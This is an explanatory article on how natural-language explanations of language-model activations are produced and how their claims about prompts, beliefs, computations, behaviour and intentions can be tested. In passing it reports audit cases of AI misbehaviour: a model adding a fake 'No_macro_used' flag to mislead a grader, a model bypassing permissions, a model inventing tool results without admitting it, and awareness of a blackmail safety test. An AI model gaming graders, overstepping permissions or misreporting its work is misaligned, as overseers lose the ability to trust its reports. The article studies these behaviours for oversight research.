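# Kinds of claims in natural-language explanations of model activations, and the evidence each needs

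## What activations are and how a model can be made to describe them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Between the input and the prediction, it represents the text only as long lists of numbers, called activations, which people can't interpret by looking at them. Over about a decade, researchers built specialised tools to make activations legible. A newer, more direct family of methods feeds an activation from one language model into a second, which writes English sentences about it. The model under study is the *target model*, the one that writes is the *verbalizer*, and the text it produces is an *explanation*, whether or not it is true.

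Anthropic already uses one method of this kind, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), when it audits its Claude models before release. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes a case from the training of Claude Opus 4.8 in which the explanations pointed to reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned one. To judge what such an explanation is evidence of, a reader needs to know what an activation contains and how the verbalizer produces its text.

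### From text to activation

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has an ID number, which the model uses to look up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) in a table it learned during training (*Curved Inference*, 2025). This vector is the token's embedding. The word "bank" has the same embedding whether the text is about rivers or loans, because the vector carries no context at this stage (*Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, 2026).

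The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, usually several dozen. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from the current position and earlier ones, never from later ones. The other part, a small network known as a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as the place where the model often retrieves facts. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there:

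$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

In this equation, $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the same vector after attention has added to it but before the MLP has. The vector at any layer is therefore the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. This running total is called the *residual stream*. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), it is the only channel that carries information between parts of the model across layers and positions.

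An *activation* is the vector in that stream at one layer and one token position. In a mid-sized model, it is a few thousand numbers long. A ten-token sentence in a thirty-layer model has three hundred activations, and an NLA in its basic form takes exactly one of them as input. Bazzani and Mossing, for instance, read layer 24 of the open model Qwen3-8B, about two-thirds of the way through the model.

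### What an activation holds

Part of the vector is information about the earlier text, which attention has copied from previous positions. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in a standard transformer two different prompts give different vectors at the last token, except in cases that have probability zero. They then ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts that produced the same vector. They also built an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the vectors at every position of a layer. It works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the recorded vector. Recovering the prompt from a single vector is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work. The proof therefore means that nobody can assume the prompt is absent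 from a single activation, though it doesn't show that a verbalizer can read the whole prompt from it.

Activations also contain information from the model's weights, the numbers set by training. When a prompt names a city, for example, the MLPs can add facts about the city that the prompt doesn't state. The clearest demonstrations use a planted fact. Cywiński and colleagues trained twenty versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game in which each version hints at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, took activations from these models on prompts that did not contain the word, passed them to a verbalizer and asked what the word was. The verbalizer got it right 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier technique that uses the model's internals. That rate is low, but neither the prompts nor the verbalizer's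 training linked any of these models to its word, so the correct answers suggest that the verbalizer got the word from the activations. Accuracy also depends on the layer. For six similar models built on Qwen3-8B, Bazzani and Mossing's NLA named the word more reliably from an earlier layer than from layer 24, on which it was trained.

An activation can also hold intermediate results. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude Haiku 3.5 answers "Austin". Neither the question nor the answer mentions Texas, but Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found an internal component corresponding to Texas that became active before the answer appeared. When they swapped it for one corresponding to California, the model answered "Sacramento". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) treats this case as the standard for explaining an internal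 state, because the test was separate from the explanation and could have refuted it.

The numbers in the vector aren't labeled as belonging to the prompt, to stored facts or to an unfinished calculation, and the verbalizer receives them all at once. An explanation may make a claim about Dallas and a claim about Texas with equal confidence, even though reading the prompt is enough to check the first and only an experiment can check the second.

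### Getting a second model to write

The methods differ in how their makers train the verbalizer, and some leave it untrained, but they all obtain an explanation in much the same way. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, proceed like this:

1. They run the target model on a text as usual and record the vector at one layer and one position.
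2. They take a second model with the same architecture and give it a fixed written prompt. The prompt asks for a description of a vector's "semantic content" in four or five snippets, and it contains a placeholder token at the spot where the vector belongs.
3. The second model looks up the embeddings of the prompt's tokens. At the placeholder, the researchers throw the embedding away and insert the recorded vector instead, multiplied by a constant. In their open models the constant is large. They suspect that a large vector gets through the early layers more or less intact, until it reaches depths where the weights can make use of it.
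4. The second model writes its answer token by token, as it would for any prompt. It draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities, so a second run on the same vector can give a different explanation.

The third step is unusual because an embedding normally represents a single token, while the inserted vector comes from deep inside another run. An ordinary language model has not been trained with such vectors in that position. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the target model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so they train it first. An earlier method, Patchscopes, inserts the vector into an unmodified model and relies on the model's existing abilities. Barez and colleagues warn that this can distort or lose some of the information in the vector.

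In Karvonen and colleagues' version, the verbalizer, called an *activation oracle*, receives a specific question instead of the general request, and it can take several vectors at once, each at its own placeholder. They scale each vector to the same length as the one already at its placeholder and then add the two, because replacing the existing vector caused trouble in training. In both versions, the verbalizer works from the vector or vectors, the instruction and its own weights, without seeing the text that the target model read.

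### Three sources for one sentence

The verbalizer's own weights complicate the interpretation of its explanations. A sentence in an explanation can come from the *input text*, which the activation partly preserves, or from the *target model's internal state*, meaning a stored fact or an intermediate result that the text does not contain. It can also come from the *verbalizer's own knowledge*, since the verbalizer is a full language model and can add details that usually accompany the little it has picked up from the activation.

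*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a question about which country a person named Alice comes from. The verbalizer could give the same answer in two different cases. In the first, the target model has learned Alice's country, the activation carries that information, and the verbalizer reports it. In the second, the verbalizer recovers only the name from the activation and answers from its own associations with that name.

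To test whether the second route occurs in practice, Li and colleagues trained a verbalizer, but not the target model, on facts about invented people. They then gave the target model text containing those people's names and asked the verbalizer about them. A faithful readout would have scored zero, because the target model's activations could not contain the facts. The two methods scored between 12% and 50%, depending on the method and the attribute. Guessing may explain some of this, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but it probably doesn't explain the 45% that one method scored on favourite foods with a single answer per question. The models were small, and both methods predate NLAs. Karvonen and colleagues, using a more broadly trained verbalizer, recovered biographical facts that only the target model had learned, so verbalizers do read information from the target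 model's internal state in some cases.

The verbalizer usually begins as a copy of the target model or of a close relative. The two share almost everything they learned in training, so a correct fact in an explanation could have come from either model. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its experiments. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that their verbalizer could in principle infer more than the activation encodes and describe structure that is not there.

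### Other instruments

Since the wording of an explanation does not give away its source, researchers check it with tools that work differently.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. Researchers fit the weights using activations with known labels, such as those from true and false statements. If the probe also does well on new examples, the activation contains information about the label, but Barez and colleagues stress that later layers may never use it.

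A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions, or *features*, and reconstructs each activation as a sum of a few of them. Training does not label the features, so a person or another model has to name each one afterwards from the texts on which it is most active, and the name can be wrong.

An *attribution graph* shows which features contributed to which others, and finally to the output, for one prompt. The Texas finding began as such a graph. Researchers build the graph from a substitute model that imitates the target model and has readable components, so it remains a hypothesis about the target model until an intervention on that model confirms it.

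*Steering* is an intervention in which researchers add a chosen vector to the target model's activations while it runs and observe how the output changes. One way to get the vector is by subtraction. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers took the activations on a prompt that announced a test and subtracted those on a matched prompt that didn't.

A *model organism* is a model that researchers have trained to have a known hidden trait, such as the secret words of the guessing-game models. They can therefore check an explanation against the right answer, which they don't have for an ordinary model. But a planted trait may be easier to read than one that arose by itself, so 90% of the guessing-game models' training data was general chat.

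### One explanation, read closely

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and read the activation at the line break after it. The model had not yet produced its second line, which would end in "a starving rabbit". The NLA's explanation of that one vector includes these fragments:

- "Limerick/poem structure with humorous punchline pattern"
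- "Can you fix this poem? I need some rhymes"
- "likely about a rabbit character who steals/eats carrots"
- "Final token "rabbit" followed by newline"

The first fragment describes the genre and is roughly right, though a couplet is not a limerick. The second looks like a quotation from the prompt, but the prompt doesn't contain those words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's announcement of the method, identifies another line of the same explanation, about wearing a white jacket, as a similar invention. It is harder to tell where the rabbit in the third fragment came from, because no rabbit had appeared in the text so far. The target model may already have chosen its rhyme, or the verbalizer may have inferred the animal from the carrot and the need to rhyme with "grab it". The last fragment is false as a description of the text, because the line ends in "it"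 and a comma, but the model did go on to end the couplet with "rabbit".

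## Splitting an explanation into claims and sorting them into five kinds

The fragment about a final token "rabbit" could describe the text or the model's next line, and its truth depends on which. Most explanations pose this problem, because a single one can mix claims about the prompt, what the target model treats as true, the steps it carried out, what it will write and what it is trying to achieve.

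Sorting the statements into these five kinds comes before testing them. The five kinds combine distinctions that several research groups have drawn for their own purposes. They are a way to organize the statements and are not an established standard.

### The five kinds

During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, testers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and told it to use a code-execution tool. They had rigged the tool to return 492. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model answered 491 and did not mention that the tool had disagreed. An observer could make five quite different statements about this episode:

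| Kind | Example | Question that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt claim | The tool returned 492. | Could a reader settle this from the transcript alone? |
| Belief claim | The model takes 491 to be the right answer. | Could this be true of the model even if the model were mistaken? |
| Computation claim | The model worked out 491 while reading the problem and answered from that result. | Does this name a step between reading and answering, so that changing the step should change the answer? |
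| Behaviour claim | The model would have answered 491 whatever the tool returned. | Could someone settle this by running the model and reading only its output? |
| Intention claim | The model is trying to hide the tool's result from the user. | Does this name an outcome that the output is supposed to bring about? |

A prompt claim is true if the text states or entails it and false if the text contradicts it. Many claims are neither, and Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, call these "unsupported". They require the judge model to quote the passage behind each true or false verdict. Only the text up to the activation's position counts. The NLA paper prints both lines of the couplet, so a careless check would find "rabbit" in the transcript and mark a claim as true when it was false of the text the model had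 read.

A belief claim is true if the model represents something as being the case and its later processing treats it that way, whether or not it really is the case. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to prompts written entirely in English, and in one transcript the NLA's explanations referred to Russian before any plausible cue had appeared. "The user is a Russian speaker" is false there as a prompt claim, but the corresponding belief claim may still be true, which would explain the reply. A belief claim is false if the model doesn't have the information, or if it has the information but doesn't accept it, for instance when the user asserted it and the model rejects it.

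A computation claim can fail because the step never happened or because it had no effect on the output. For example, Opus 4.6 might have worked out 491 while reading the problem, then worked it out again while writing its answer without using the first result. For this reason, Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, warns that an explanation mentioning a concept shows only what the verbalizer wrote, not whether the rest of the network reads that concept from the activation.

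A behaviour claim is true if the target model's outputs match it. It can be about the present run, the share of many runs that go a certain way, or what would happen with a different prompt. To be testable, it has to be specific enough to fail, and "the model would have answered differently" is too vague. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses a template that requires this detail. The template specifies a behaviour that a judge can recognise in a single response, its current rate, one edit to the prompt, and a minimum change in that rate of 30 percentage points in either direction.

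An intention claim is true if the model produces its output because of the effect that output would have, and false if the output has some other cause. The output alone rarely shows which is the case. A model could write "491" because it relied on its own arithmetic instead of the tool's result, or because writing "491" would keep the tool's result from the user.

### Claims that bring others with them

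An intention claim usually implies at least one belief claim and one behaviour claim. In a training transcript from Claude Mythos Preview, the model was told to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True" to its script. According to the NLA's explanations, the variable was meant to mislead a grader. If that is right, the model must believe that a grader will assess the script and look at the variable, which is a belief claim. It should also omit the variable, or at least include it less often, when there is no grader, which is a behaviour claim.

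If the variable turned up just as often in ungraded work, that would be strong evidence against the intention claim, however explicit the explanation was. But confirming both implied claims would not establish the intention, because they would also be true of a model that had merely learned to attach signs of compliance to graded work.

With belief claims, the behaviour claim is easier to overlook. Karvonen and colleagues quote a recent system card, the report that a developer publishes about a new model, which says that "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". The quote explicitly describes only a belief, but they point out that it reassures readers only because it suggests that the model would not have bypassed the permissions if it had not considered this legitimate, which is a claim about behaviour.

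Computation claims also imply something about behaviour, but only under a change to the model's internals. In the Dallas example, the claim about Texas implied that replacing Texas with California inside the model would change the answer. Prompt claims imply nothing about the model, because it may not use every sentence in the prompt.

### The sorting procedure

Sorting an explanation takes four steps, in this order.

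1. Cut the text into single assertions, each of which could be true while its neighbours are false. Lek and colleagues print an explanation of a passage about the singer Jonn Hart, which gives his real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation offers three other "actual" or "real" names in one sentence. It is right that the passage gives a real name and wrong about the name three times over, and a single verdict on the sentence would hide this.
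2. Restore the missing subject. Verbalizers write in note form ("humorous punchline pattern"), so the reader has to supply "the text contains", "the model takes it that" or "the model will write". Where two of these make sense, both versions go on the list.
3. Sort each version with the questions in the table above, and note the token position at which researchers took the activation.
4. Write the implied claims underneath, and mark which of them the explanation contains and which the reader has added.

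Splitting an explanation into small claims also matters for experiments on single claims. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changes one claim at a time to see whether the NLA's reconstruction of the activation depends on it. Dingeto finds that an edit that changes more than the target claim can make the dependence look several times larger than it is.

The token position matters most for claims about deception. In the tool episode, the explanations mention deception and awareness of an error only at the token where the model gives its answer, not at earlier tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read them as signs that the model had registered a discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. Karvonen and colleagues note more generally that researchers often take such readings after the model has acted, and that a representation of past deception could be very different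 from an intent to deceive.

The fourth step guards against reading causal claims into explanations that don't make them, which is a hard habit to notice in oneself. For their prompt-edit study, Karvonen and colleagues had a language model search NLA explanations for explicit statements that a given feature of the prompt caused a given behaviour. It found such a statement in 0.6% of the cases where the feature did drive the behaviour. The explanations nearly always described the feature and the behaviour separately. A causal claim in an audit report was therefore probably added by someone reading the explanations.

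### The couplet explanation, assertion by assertion

The target model had read only the words "A rhyming couplet:" and the line about the carrot, and it then wrote the second line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The explanation printed in the NLA paper has five paragraphs, which split into 27 assertions. The last column compares each assertion with the prompt, the second line, or both.

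| | Assertion, with its subject restored | Kind | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The text is a limerick or another kind of poem. | Prompt | A poem, but no limerick |
| 2 | The text has a humorous punchline pattern. | Prompt | Unsupported |
| 3 | The text contains "He grabbed the carrot and ate it quick, rabbit". | Prompt | False |
| 4 | The verse is about an animal. | Prompt or belief | Unsupported by the prompt, which has only "he" |
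| 5 | The verse is likely to complete a joke or rhyme about a rabbit. | Prompt or behaviour | Unsupported by the prompt; the second line ends in "rabbit" |
| 6 | The next line may be "Because he was a greedy rabbit" or a similar one about a rabbit's habit. | Behaviour | Wrong line, right last word |
| 7 | The text has the format of an informal, playful poetry collection. | Prompt | Playful, but no collection |
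| 8 | The text has the header "Foolish poetry!" | Prompt | False |
| 9 | The text contains "He saw the carrot and quickly grabbed it". | Prompt | False as a quotation, close as a paraphrase |
| 10 | The text follows the pattern of children's verse or nonsense poetry. | Prompt | A fair description |
| 11 | The verse is likely about a rabbit character who steals or eats carrots. | Prompt, belief or behaviour | Unsupported by the prompt; the second line has a rabbit, but only in a comparison |
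| 12 | The text is fragmentary amateur content on varied topics. | Prompt | False |
| 13 | The text contains a request to fix a poem. | Prompt | False |
| 14 | The text contains a line about a white jacket and painting. | Prompt | False |
| 15 | The text is a casual, silly writing exercise. | Prompt | Unsupported, though plausible |
| 16 | A "rabbit line" likely continues a joke about an animal that spots the carrot. | Prompt or behaviour | No such line in the prompt; a line with a rabbit follows |
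| 17 | The text follows a recognizable joke template. | Prompt | Unsupported |
| 18 | The line about grabbing the carrot is the second of two. | Prompt | False: it is the first |
| 19 | The verse has a line "A hopping, hungry rabbit". | Prompt or behaviour | False of the prompt; the second line does combine hunger and a rabbit |
| 20 | The verse reveals who its subject is. | Prompt or behaviour | False of both lines |
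| 21 | The next line may be "Because he was a rabbit" or one about an actor in a rabbit suit. | Behaviour | Wrong line |
| 22 | The last token of the text is "rabbit". | Prompt | False |
| 23 | The text ends in a line break. | Prompt | True |
| 24 | The line before the break is "Snatched the carrot and ate it quick". | Prompt | False |
| 25 | The next line may be "He was a hungry rabbit" or one of two alternatives. | Behaviour | Wrong line, but hunger and a rabbit both occur |
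| 26 | The ending is likely a humorous reveal. | Prompt or behaviour | Unsupported by the prompt; the second line reveals nothing |
| 27 | The ending refers to a character who behaves like a rabbit. | Behaviour | Roughly right |

Of the 27 claims, sixteen are plain prompt claims, four are behaviour claims, and seven fit more than one kind. The plain prompt claims do badly, and every passage that the explanation presents as a quotation from the prompt is invented or altered. The behaviour claims match the subject of the continuation better than its wording, but this comparison rests on the one continuation that the paper prints, and a proper check would sample many.

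The table has no computation claim or intention claim, and the word "plan" does not appear in the explanation. Yet Anthropic's announcement of the method describes these explanations as showing that Opus 4.6 "plans" to end its rhyme with "rabbit". Reaching that conclusion from the forecast (the next line will have a rabbit in it) requires adding a computation claim (the model had settled on "rabbit" by the line break) and then an intention claim (it composed the second line to arrive at that word). Both additions may be right, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have separate evidence for the first from steering the model with an edited explanation. But a reader who writes "the NLA says the model plans its rhyme" wrongly attributes both claims to the explanation.

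### Wording that fits more than one kind

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether the model will resort to blackmail. In a simulated company, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to replace it and that he is having an affair. The NLA's explanations for such transcripts include the phrase "this is a safety evaluation context". This is correct as a description of the transcript, and an alert reader could have written it without any activations. The phrase can also be read as a belief claim, meaning that the model believes it is being tested. If true, that would cast doubt on the model's good behaviour.

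Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to make this distinction when they built an automatic grader to count explanations that show awareness of being tested. They had trouble separating explanations that refer to a test from those that only describe a task's format or subject. Two of them graded 186 explanations by hand and reached 97% agreement with the grader. That agreement is good evidence that the grader applies their rule, but much weaker evidence that the rule identifies beliefs. For example, the rule counts "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness (SWE-bench is a well-known set of programming problems), although the phrase could equally well describe the prompt.

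The researchers also varied the conditions, for example by making the prompts more realistic, and the count changed as they expected. Šekrst and Geld accept from this that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but they object that a state representing benchmark formatting, or the artificiality of a prompt, would have changed in the same way. The phrase should be listed twice, once as a claim about the prompt, which is settled, and once as a claim about belief, which is still open.

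Facts that can be inferred from a text but aren't stated in it cause a different difficulty. Bazzani and Mossing used blog posts by authors of known age, English essays by native speakers of nine languages, and prose from books written between 1700 and 1920. They asked Qwen3-8B for the author's age group, the author's native language or the period, using 32 phrasings. With almost every phrasing, the model did better when given NLA explanations of its activations than when given the text. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B.

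For such attributes, the answer to "Could a reader settle this from the transcript alone?" therefore depends on the reader. Opus 4.8 often could and Qwen3-8B mostly couldn't, so we have to specify the reader when asking. The belief claim is also harder to establish than the accuracy suggests. If an explanation says an essay's author is a native speaker of Japanese and the records agree, the statement about the author is true. But, as with Alice's country, the verbalizer may have drawn that conclusion instead of Qwen3-8B.

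"Likely to continue with X" can mean at least three things: that texts of this genre tend to continue with X, that this particular document does, or that the target model will write X. Lek and colleagues test the last two separately. In one test, a judge uses the explanation to pick the document's true continuation from ten candidates. In the other, the judge uses it to predict whether the target model will answer a user's message, refuse, or ask for clarification, and the prediction is correct if it matches the model's actual response. These two readings differ little for an activation from a web page, since the model's whole task there is to predict the page, but they can differ a lot in a chat, where a request may suggest that a helpful reply is coming when the model is about to refuse.

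The word "likely" is weak evidence of a forecast, because verbalizers learn it as a matter of style. Before the main training of their NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues teach the verbalizer to imitate summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of various texts. In their instructions for these summaries, they recommend probabilistic language such as "often" and "typically", ask what a language model reading the text must be "thinking about", and require a last item on the very end of the text. The couplet explanation follows this pattern closely, including a closing paragraph about a final token.

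For the same reason, a verb such as "knows" or "plans" does not settle which kind of claim a sentence makes. The verb may be part of the inherited style, or it may describe a character in the text. A verbalizer's output can depend heavily on the examples it began with. In Zhang and Turner (2026), *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 99.3% of the statements from NLAs that started from implausible summaries were implausible, yet their reconstructions were nearly as accurate as those of ordinary NLAs.

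An explanation can also make a belief claim without such a verb. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases in which the model invented a result without admitting it. A judge then looked in the explanations for signs that the model knew it was being untruthful, and counted phrases such as "mock license records". That phrase doesn't mention anyone knowing anything, so it becomes a belief claim only if the reader supplies the model as the subject. A reader could also take it to mean "the text contains mock license records", which is true of what the model had just written.

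### Where the distinctions come from, and where they blur

The distinction between prompt claims and other claims follows Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who measured how often explanations make false claims about the input text and stated that the results do not carry over to claims about the model's cognition. Lek and colleagues make a similar distinction by excluding predictions of future text and claims about hidden computation from their judge's score. The contrast between what a model believed and what it would have done comes from Karvonen and colleagues' prompt-edit study.

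Bazzani and Mossing separate facts about the text from facts about counterfactual behaviour using two similar tests. In both, the target model reads a series of multiple-choice questions in which a black square marks one option. The older test, from the NLA paper, checks whether an explanation correctly reports that the square marks the right answers. Bazzani and Mossing instead put the square on a wrong option in the last question and ask whether it changed the model's answer. The transcript shows whether the square marks the right answers, but finding out whether it changed the model's answer requires running the model again without the misleading square.

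They compare another of their tests to work by Hu and Greenblatt (2026), who grade explanations of a model's answers to maths problems under seven headings. The problem statement falls under prompt claims and the model's output under behaviour claims. The method, the intermediate values, the coherence of the reasoning and the mistake behind a wrong answer all concern computation. The seventh heading, the correct answer to the problem, fits none of the five kinds because it is a fact of mathematics. It becomes a claim about the model only when someone adds that the model believes it is correct or will write it down.

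Some boundaries between the kinds are disputable. A claim that the model computed "Texas" on the way to "Austin" describes a step in reaching the answer, but it also describes something the model treats as true, that Dallas is in Texas. The claim can go under either kind, depending on whether the reader wants to know how the model reached this answer or what it treats as true.

Computation and behaviour claims overlap because the usual test of a computation claim is to change an activation and observe the output. A workable convention is to speak of behaviour when the prompt is changed and of computation when the model's internals are changed. Even with this convention, a test result can be mistaken for evidence of a stronger claim. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes two types of claim. Finding out what happens when an activation is set to a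 new value only requires setting it and observing the result. Finding out what would have happened on one particular occasion, with everything else about that occasion held fixed, requires a model of how the unobserved parts would have responded. The paper argues that most "counterfactual" claims in interpretability are of the first type but are presented as the second. For example, "The model would have refused if it had noticed the test" usually describes a difference in rates between two sets of runs.

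The most contested boundary is around belief. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited an explanation to describe even numbers as penalized instead of rewarded, then steered Opus 4.6 with the difference, and the model chose odd numbers more often. They take this as evidence that the explanation had captured a latent belief. Šekrst and Geld reply that a representation of the task's instructions, or just a disposition towards one kind of output, would have responded to the steering in the same direction. On their reading, the experiment supports a causal claim about the model's internals but leaves open whether the cause should be called a belief.

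## Which kinds of claim each method produces, and what its training rewards

Training corrects a verbalizer only on what the training target measures. If the target is a fact about the prompt, training checks the verbalizer's claims about the prompt, but not any claims it makes about beliefs or intentions. To assess a method, we therefore need to know where its correct answers come from. The earliest methods had none. Later methods take them from text the researchers already had, the target model's own answers, the measured results of interventions, or the activation itself.

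### Patching without training

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) takes a vector from one run of a language model and inserts it into a run on a different prompt, written to draw out a particular piece of information. In an example from the project page, the vector comes from the token "CEO", and the second prompt shows several tokens that each appear twice. A model that continues the pattern will name the token the vector came from. SelfIE (2024) inserts a vector in a similar way and prompts the model to say what the vector means.

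Neither method has a training target, so neither checks any kind of claim. The second prompt determines which kind is produced. The repetition prompt can only produce a prompt claim, while a request to describe the model's beliefs would probably produce a belief claim regardless of what the vector contained.

Newer papers use both methods as baselines. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran SelfIE on sparse autoencoder features at five vector scales and counted only the best of the five answers. A judge model still scored SelfIE 40 out of 100, compared with 76 for a model they had trained for the task. Karvonen and colleagues found that untrained models answered yes/no questions about a text at close to chance, although they suspect the question format was more to blame than a lack of ability.

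### Known text as the answer key

Training a verbalizer on right answers requires knowing what some activations contain. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, got around this by planting the content themselves. Their recipe has three steps:

1. They put an instruction, which they call a control, in front of an ordinary piece of dialogue. The control might tell the assistant to talk like a pirate.
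2. They have GPT write questions and answers about the control.
3. They run the target model on the combined text, insert its activations into a copy of the target model (the decoder), and finetune the decoder until it gives GPT's answers.

In one item from this dataset, printed by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asks for a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics in the next response, then asks whether there is any thought-provoking idea the assistant would like to discuss. The decoder must say how the assistant engages the user, and the right answer is that it presents logical paradoxes about quantum mechanics. GPT derived such answers from the instruction, so this one would have counted as right whatever the target model went on to say. Training therefore checks a claim about the prompt, even though the answer is worded as a claim about the model's behaviour. The abstract of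 *LatentQA* discloses this, calling the dataset "pseudo-labeled".

In some of the examples, the decoder receives activations only from the dialogue after the control. It can then answer correctly only if the target model retained the instruction, so it learns to read something the target model kept. It is unclear how far this skill extends, and Barez and colleagues list generalisation among the method's open problems.

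Karvonen and colleagues kept the question-and-answer format for their activation oracles and widened the training data to about a million examples.

| Task | Examples | Typical question | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby text | 600,000 | Which tokens came before, or after, these activations? | The document itself |
| Classification | 336,000 | Is this sentiment positive? Is this statement true? | Labels from seven existing datasets |
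| Planted instructions | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? | GPT's answers in the LatentQA data |

Half of the nearby-text questions ask for the tokens that follow. The right answer is the document's real continuation, whether or not the target model would have written it, so these questions don't train behaviour claims. Karvonen and colleagues mention training on the target model's own outputs as a possible improvement.

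The true/false statements similarly fall just short of belief claims, because the label records whether the statement is true in the world rather than whether the target model believes it. If the target model believes a false statement, training would penalize an oracle for correctly reporting that belief. The oracle also doesn't practice expressing uncertainty in training, so it will often answer when it has little evidence.

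A verbalizer can learn more than its training target requires. Of two training mixtures with 400,000 examples each, the one with 60% of its examples on recovering nearby text did better on most measures than the one with only classification and planted instructions. Those measures included questions about facts that appear nowhere in the prompt. Training on text recovery evidently makes a verbalizer better at reading activations in general.

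Training a model to reproduce the text before an activation can also interfere with its learning to answer questions about that activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained copies of Claude Opus 4.6 on this reproduction task and then finetuned them on the LatentQA questions. When the first stage had run for two or three million sequences, the resulting oracles attempted to reproduce the preceding text in one of the tests instead of answering the question.

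### The target model's own answers

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, place a bottleneck between the activation and the verbalizer. An encoder compares the activation $a$ with 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, and keeps only the 16 that score highest:

$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b)$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is one concept, $b$ is a learned offset, TopK sets all but the highest scores to zero, and $W_{\text{emb}}$ turns the remaining scores back into a vector. The decoder, a finetuned copy of the target model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, receives $a'$ and a question. The encoder never receives the question, so its choice of concepts can't depend on it.

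In the first stage of training, the target model reads two 16-token stretches of web text. The decoder must predict the next 16 tokens from the concepts found in the second stretch. The right answer is again the document's actual text. Huang and colleagues also tried using the target model's own predictions as the right answer, but the results were slightly worse.

The second stage uses dialogues in which the target model has made an assumption about the user, such as the user's job or marital status. A dialogue was kept only if the target model's answers to several questions about it consistently fitted the assumption. The decoder then learns to answer multiple-choice questions about what the assistant assumes. Consistent answers are decent evidence that the target model's later processing relies on the assumption, so this is the closest any of these methods comes to checking belief claims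 in training. However, Huang and colleagues call the labels noisy, and the check covers only attributes of users, 78 in all, with gender and age held back for testing.

Researchers can also ask the finished decoder about other things. Huang and colleagues gave the target model 50 harmful requests, and it refused them all, usually citing the user's safety. They asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself. About half the time, the decoder named legal liability as the reason for refusing. In support, Huang and colleagues note that a concept related to legal matters was among the most active in 48 of the 50 cases. This is weak support, because the concept's label also covers full stops and references to future events. Even if the label covered only legal matters, the concept's activity would show only that the target model represented them, and Huang and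 colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to design an experiment that directly tests why a model refused.

The same decoder did better on an arithmetic mistake. Llama often says that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and the decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of such cases. Earlier work had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error. The decoder's training included neither this claim nor the one about liability, but an intervention on the target model supports this one.

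### The measured results of interventions

Li, Guo and colleagues made such interventions the answer key. They choose an experiment $T$ that answers a question $q$ about the target model $M$, run it many times, and train a second model to write down the result. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log p\big(T(M,q) \mid q\big)\right]$$

so training raises the probability $p$ that the model assigns to the measured outcome. One of their experiments swaps activations:

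1. The target model reads "Paris is the capital of" and answers "France".
2. It reads "Rome is the capital of", and the researchers record its activations at one token, averaged over a block of layers.
3. They insert the recorded vector at the same place in the Paris run and note whether the answer changes, and to what.
4. The second model receives the Paris sentence, the position, the layers and the vector, and must state the outcome.

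A copy of Qwen3-8B trained to explain Qwen3-8B predicted the whole outcome correctly in 64% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B did so in 54% after the same training, and an untrained Qwen3-8B did so in 5%. These predictions are computation claims because they concern a change to the model's internals, and each had a measured answer. They are also very limited, because a correct prediction establishes that the activation at "Paris" matters for the answer but doesn't identify an intermediate step such as "Texas".

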